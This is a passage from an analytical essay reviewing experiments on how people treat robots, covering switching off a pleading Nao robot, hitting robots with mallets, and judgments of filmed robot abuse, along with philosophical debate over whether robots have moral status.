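A newer experiment complicates this explanation. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students beforehand to switch off a Nao robot after a task. When the students were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. The researchers counted 35 students (33 percent) as not switching it off, close to the 30 percent in the 2018 study. The rate hardly depended on whether the student had worked as the robot's equal, as its supervisor or independently of it.

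An instruction therefore doesn't guarantee immediate obedience. But the 35 include people who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter reassured them that switching the robot off wouldn't harm it, and according to the description of the procedure, everyone eventually switched it off. In 2007 a person with the same doubts had nobody in the room to ask, and the data would have shown only that they were slow. There was also no group with a silent robot, so the 33 percent can't all be attributed to the plea.

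Bartneck told Popular Science in 2018 that people perceive robots as "somewhat alive", but added, "The robots of today do not care". In his view, people who leave a pleading robot on are granting it a moral status it doesn't have.

### Hesitation as a measure

The 2018 experiment also casts doubt on hesitation as a sign of perceived life. Horstmann and colleagues started the clock after the plea had ended and expected people to hesitate longest over the chatty robot. The opposite happened. People took 14.4 seconds to switch off an objecting robot that had been impersonal, but only 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty. With a silent robot they took four to five seconds. The researchers suggest that an emotional outburst from an impersonal robot surprised people, who then needed time to make sense of it. Those who had talked to the chatty robot liked it more, and this went with more stress afterwards,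 but not with longer hesitation. (The times leave out everyone who left the robot on, and these may have been the most reluctant people.)

A later study gives better evidence that hesitation partly reflects empathy. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small robotic bug with a mallet. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others waited 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for the rest. This difference would be hard to explain if people had hesitated only because the robot looked expensive. People also waited longer if they had first read a short story about the robot. But they waited about equally long whether the bug had been moving or still, which raises a doubt about Bartneck's approach, since he relied on movement to make a robot seem alive.

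Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, told participants to hit a Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, stopped them as they stood up to do it, and interviewed them. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 30 said they had needed time to process the instruction, 25 had worried about the cost and 18 had been distracted by the mallet, which was heavier than they expected. About half (33) described the robot as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. Only three refused to hit it, but 37 said they hadn't wanted to and had agreed because they thought the experiment required it. People can therefore obey despite considerable reluctance, and can hesitate for a few seconds for reasons unrelated to the robot's perceived moral status.

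People's descriptions of a robot can also mislead. In Oberlender and Erel (2025), *It was Tragic*, 40 students switched off an industrial robotic arm that did not plead. When the arm lost power and collapsed, 17 of 20 described it in negative terms, such as "dying". When it slowly folded up before losing power, 3 of 20 were negative, and most said something like "going to sleep". Yet the group that saw the collapse rated the arm as less animate than the other group did. People can evidently say that a robot died without thinking of it as especially alive, so the fact that participants in the hammer study talked of killing the robot is weak evidence that they saw it as animate.

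## Later studies: condemning abuse, taking part in it, and what robots are owed

The Eindhoven participants shocked, smashed or switched off a robot because an experimenter told them to. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, concede that the hammer experiment may therefore have measured obedience rather than abuse. They also point out that ethics boards may reject such experiments, that advanced robots are too expensive to destroy, and that people rarely bully a robot while a researcher is studying them. They instead showed people someone else abusing a robot or a human and asked how acceptable the abuse was. The 2005 experiment could not have included a human victim.

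### The same abuse of a human and a robot

In June 2019 the special-effects company Corridor Digital released a video in which engineers torment Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, until it turns on them. Corridor had filmed a human actor in the role, then replaced him with a computer-animated Atlas that matched his movements. The company therefore had two versions of the same abuse, one with a human victim and one with a robot. It gave both to the researchers, who cut each into 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults to gunfire, and two clips in which the victim fights back.

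Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people online and randomly assigned them to the human or the robot version. Participants rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale: forbidden, unacceptable, frowned upon, discretionary, suggested, called for, required. Lower ratings meant stronger condemnation.

| Average acceptability | Human victim | Robot victim | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse (127 people analysed) | 2.40 | 2.53 | .275 |
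| Abuse (all 166 people) | 2.41 | 2.61 | .076 |
| Victim fights back (127 people) | 3.74 | 2.99 | .003 |

Bartneck and Keijsers had predicted from the media equation that people would condemn the abuse equally, and they conclude that participants considered it equally immoral. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.36 points. This excludes a gap of even half a step on the scale, so people clearly did not, on average, dismiss the abuse of the robot. However, the standard deviation was only about 0.67 points, so the study can't rule out a gap of 0.36 points, or about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect.

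Participants also agreed less about the abuse of the robot than about the abuse of the human. The standard deviation was 0.80 for the robot and 0.49 for the human, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Some participants probably judged the abuse of the robot much more leniently than others did.

The researchers dropped 39 people, 34 because they found the clips unrealistic and five because they had seen the video before. Of the 34, 23 had watched the real human and 11 the animated robot, perhaps because the actor moved stiffly to imitate a machine. The people they dropped were also less inclined to anthropomorphise, and such people may well be more tolerant of robot abuse. With everyone included, the gap grows to 0.20 points, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.42. Bartneck and Keijsers argue that keeping people who didn't believe the clips would have caused a worse bias. That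 is a reasonable worry, but dropping more people from one group than the other after random assignment makes the groups less comparable, so I would give the full sample at least as much weight.

The design may also have made the two ratings more alike. Each participant saw only one kind of victim, and "unacceptable" may mean something milder for a robot than for a man. People can call kicking a vending machine unacceptable without thinking it as bad as kicking a stranger. The victims also showed few signs of distress beyond some stumbling, so the man may have seemed less hurt than he would in a real attack.

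### Fighting back

Participants were less tolerant of a victim's violent response to earlier abuse (reactive aggression) when the victim was the robot. On average they rated the human's response close to "discretionary" and the robot's at "frowned upon", although the movements were the same. They also rated the robot's response about one point more abusive on a separate scale, which statistically accounted for the whole difference in acceptability. This explains little, because "abusive" and "unacceptable" mean nearly the same thing here.

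Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve as much protection from harm as humans, but don't have the same right to defend themselves. They compare this with the Robovie experiment, in which slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to harm the robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. Many people similarly accept that a farmer may own and kill a cow but not torment it.

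The researchers also suggest that people expect robots to be more rational than humans, or that films have taught people to fear robot uprisings. A simpler possibility is that a kick from a metal machine looks more dangerous than one from a man.

Participants may have condemned the original abuse because they saw the robot as a humanlike victim, or because they objected to bullying regardless of the victim. Bartneck and Keijsers favour the first explanation, because participants distinguished between human and robot once the victim fought back, and so were not condemning all abusive behaviour equally.

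I don't find this convincing. If participants had seen the robot as humanlike, they should have excused its self-defence as readily as the man's. Someone who dislikes bullies could condemn kicking the robot as much as kicking the man and still be more alarmed by a violent machine. Equal condemnation of the abuse is weak evidence that people give robots the same moral status as humans.

### The reasons people give

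In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three clips, about 35 seconds long, and asked them to explain their reactions. In one clip, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot, and in the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. The uncanny valley is the theory that robots that look almost human make people uneasy, and the researchers wanted to know whether this unease also reduces moral concern.

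| Average | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry facial expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Participants found the two-legged robot the eeriest, but its treatment made them about as angry as the humanoid's, and angrier than the spider's. Only the two-legged robot's treatment made them feel significantly guiltier than the spider's did. Software that analysed participants' faces through their webcams detected the most anger for the two-legged robot, though on average it found less than one brief expression per person.

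Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how humanlike the robots were, but the three clips also showed different kinds of abuse. The spider was the most visibly damaged but provoked the least anger, so damage alone can't explain the result. Mockery might explain it, because the people in the other two clips laughed at the robots they were kicking.

The written answers are more informative. People who saw the spider often said it was a machine without feelings and that property law protected it well enough. Those who saw the other robots talked more about the people in the clip. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Many of them condemned the abuse while insisting that the robot felt nothing. One participant wrote that a toaster in human shape is "still a toaster", but some thought the robot itself deserved protection, including one who thought it should be able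 to defend itself.

A second paper by Yang and colleagues, published in January 2026, compares participants who put more weight on care and fairness with those who put more on loyalty, authority and purity. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they responded to the different robots, although they tended to give different reasons. The paper reports the same number of participants, average age and numbers of men and women as the 2025 paper, so both apparently describe the same experiment.

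These answers support the view that people can condemn robot abuse without granting the robot much moral status. If the 2020 participants reasoned similarly, their ratings reflected their opinion of the bullies at least as much as that of the robot.

### Taking part

People who condemn abuse may still take part in it. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck (2018) measured how aggressively participants responded to a virtual robot. Participants who attributed less mind to the robot were more verbally abusive. Similarly, people who are aggressive toward other humans tend to see their victims as less capable of thought and feeling.

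The researchers also tried to make some participants feel powerful, expecting this to lower mind attribution, as it does between humans. It didn't, and the less humanlike robot received less abuse from people in the power group. The link between mind attribution and abuse is only a correlation. People may abuse a robot because they think it has no mind, or decide it has no mind because they have just insulted it.

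In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) varied what people were told about a robot. In the first experiment, 193 people read one of two introductions. One described a robot with its own personality that was proud of its past demonstrations and nervous before its first experiment. The other said the robot was programmed to appear social but felt nothing. Participants then read about someone mistreating the robot, for example by insulting it or switching it off against its wishes.

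Those who had read that the robot had a mind condemned the mistreatment more, averaging 3.27 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.96 for the others (p = .035). The robot's reaction also had a significant overall effect (p = .049). Condemnation was lowest when the robot did not react (2.86) and highest when it reacted emotionally (3.29), though the difference between these two groups was not quite significant (p = .056).

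In the second experiment, 67 people read a similar introduction and then spent ten minutes with Vector, a toy robot small enough to hold in one hand. They tried a list of commands and actions, including stroking it, calling it a bad robot and shaking it upside down. Again, those told it had a mind condemned mistreatment more (3.98 against 3.57 on a five-point scale, p = .042).

Participants also chose one of four reviews to display next to Vector at the laboratory's open day. Two were meant to be condescending, and choosing one counted as humiliating the robot. Telling people that Vector had a mind had no significant effect on this choice (p = .262). Surprisingly, people who condemned mistreatment more were more likely to choose a condescending review, with each extra point of condemnation roughly tripling the odds.

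Keijsers and colleagues conclude that making a robot seem to have a mind may not discourage people from bullying it. But the measure of humiliation was poor. One condescending review called Vector "a silly little robot", which is fairly insulting, but the other called it an "adorable robot companion" and said it was cute to watch. People in a pilot study rated the second review 3.15 on a scale from 1 (very condescending) to 5 (not condescending at all), so it was barely condescending. Someone who had grown fond of Vector might well choose it, which would explain why opponents of mistreatment seemed keener to humiliate the robot. With only 67 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a real effect of the introduction.

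A better reason to doubt that seeing a mind in a robot always protects it is that bullying means trying to hurt or humiliate someone, and people can't humiliate what they regard as a mere object. Keijsers and colleagues point out that believing a robot has a mind gives it some claim to protection but also makes it a possible target for bullying. This could help explain why some participants in the New Zealand experiment punished a robot more when they saw more of a mind in it.

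Evidence from outside the laboratory also fits. Keijsers and colleagues describe a study in which Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had abused a Robovie robot in a Japanese shopping mall without being told to. Most of these children saw the robot as more like a human than a machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. The study shows that people can mistreat a robot without thinking of it as a mere thing. It doesn't show that seeing the robot as humanlike caused the abuse, because children who left it alone may have seen it the same way.

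Abuse is therefore an unreliable measure of perceived moral status, because a person may kick a robot either because they think it can't be hurt or because they enjoy the idea of hurting it.

### Whether abusing a robot is wrong

These findings don't establish whether abusing robots is wrong, or whom it wrongs. In 2018 Bartneck told Gaffney, in *Robots, AI and Ethics*, that there was nothing "even close to a strong AI" that would justify giving robots the status of persons. But he and Keijsers argue that an act can be immoral even if its target can't suffer. In a 2024 podcast, *The One About Ethics*, Bartneck repeated that the way we treat robots "reveals much about ourselves".

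One argument for this is that people who abuse robots may become crueller to humans. Kant made a similar argument about animals, as Monash Lens explains in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*. He thought animals had no moral status of their own, but people who abused them would develop cruel habits. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that abusing robots might have this effect because people treat robots as social actors. Experiments could test this causal claim, but none of the studies described here followed participants to see how they treated people afterwards.

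The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (2020) that cruelty to a robot can reveal a real vice even if it never changes how someone treats people or animals. A little evidence suggests that behaviour towards robots reflects character, since people with more concern for others hesitated longer before hitting a robotic bug.

Sparrow also thinks that kindness to a robot, unlike cruelty, is no evidence of a person's character. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry on philosophical grounds, and Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested it in an experiment. Scimex's *Being kind to a robot makes you a good person* appears to summarise the same research. More than 140 people read stories about helping or harming robots, and they praised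 the kindness about as much as they condemned the cruelty.

This matters for Sparrow's argument because he appeals to his own intuition, which many people evidently don't share. It doesn't refute him, since most people could be wrong about what counts as a virtue. The stories also showed no particular robot, so participants may have imagined very different machines.

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) use Milgram's experiments to argue that nobody can treat a robot unjustly. Milgram's participants believed they had done something terrible, and one checked the death notices in a newspaper for fear of having killed the learner. But the learner was only acting, so the participants did him no injustice. Birhane and van Dijk say the same applies to a robot that seems to suffer, and that any harm is to the person who behaves cruelly, or to society if such behaviour becomes normal.

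The comparison explains how someone can do wrong in their own eyes without wronging the apparent victim, but it doesn't prove that robots can't be wronged. We know the actor was unharmed because he received no shocks, whereas Bartneck's students really did smash their robots. We can conclude that this did the robots no injustice only if we already accept that they had no moral status. Birhane and van Dijk defend that assumption separately, arguing that humans are living, embodied beings, while robots are artifacts that people use in their lives, and so are not the kind of thing that can have rights. That is very plausible for a toy bug, but no result from the shock or hammer experiments could confirm or refute it.

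In *Why Care About Robots?*, Mark Coeckelbergh (2018) criticises the usual way of reasoning about moral standing, which starts from a detached list of an entity's properties, such as whether it can feel pain. He takes a relational approach, in which moral status depends on how a being appears to us within our relationships with it. Birhane and van Dijk object that this makes seeing a robot as an "intelligent other" just as valid as seeing it as a mere machine.

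Keijsers and colleagues think their results support the relational view, because people judged the same treatment of the same robot differently depending on what they believed about it. But this shows only that perceived moral status depends on people's beliefs, which is consistent with moral status itself depending on the capacity to suffer. Participants condemned mistreatment more when told the robot could think and feel, so they seem to have cared about the kind of property that Coeckelbergh wants to put less weight on.

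The relational view also has trouble with a person who beats a dog, believing it is only a machine. If moral status depends on how the dog appears to that person, the beating wrongs nobody. Coeckelbergh could reply that the person ought to see the dog differently, but the obvious reason is that it feels pain, which is a fact about the dog.
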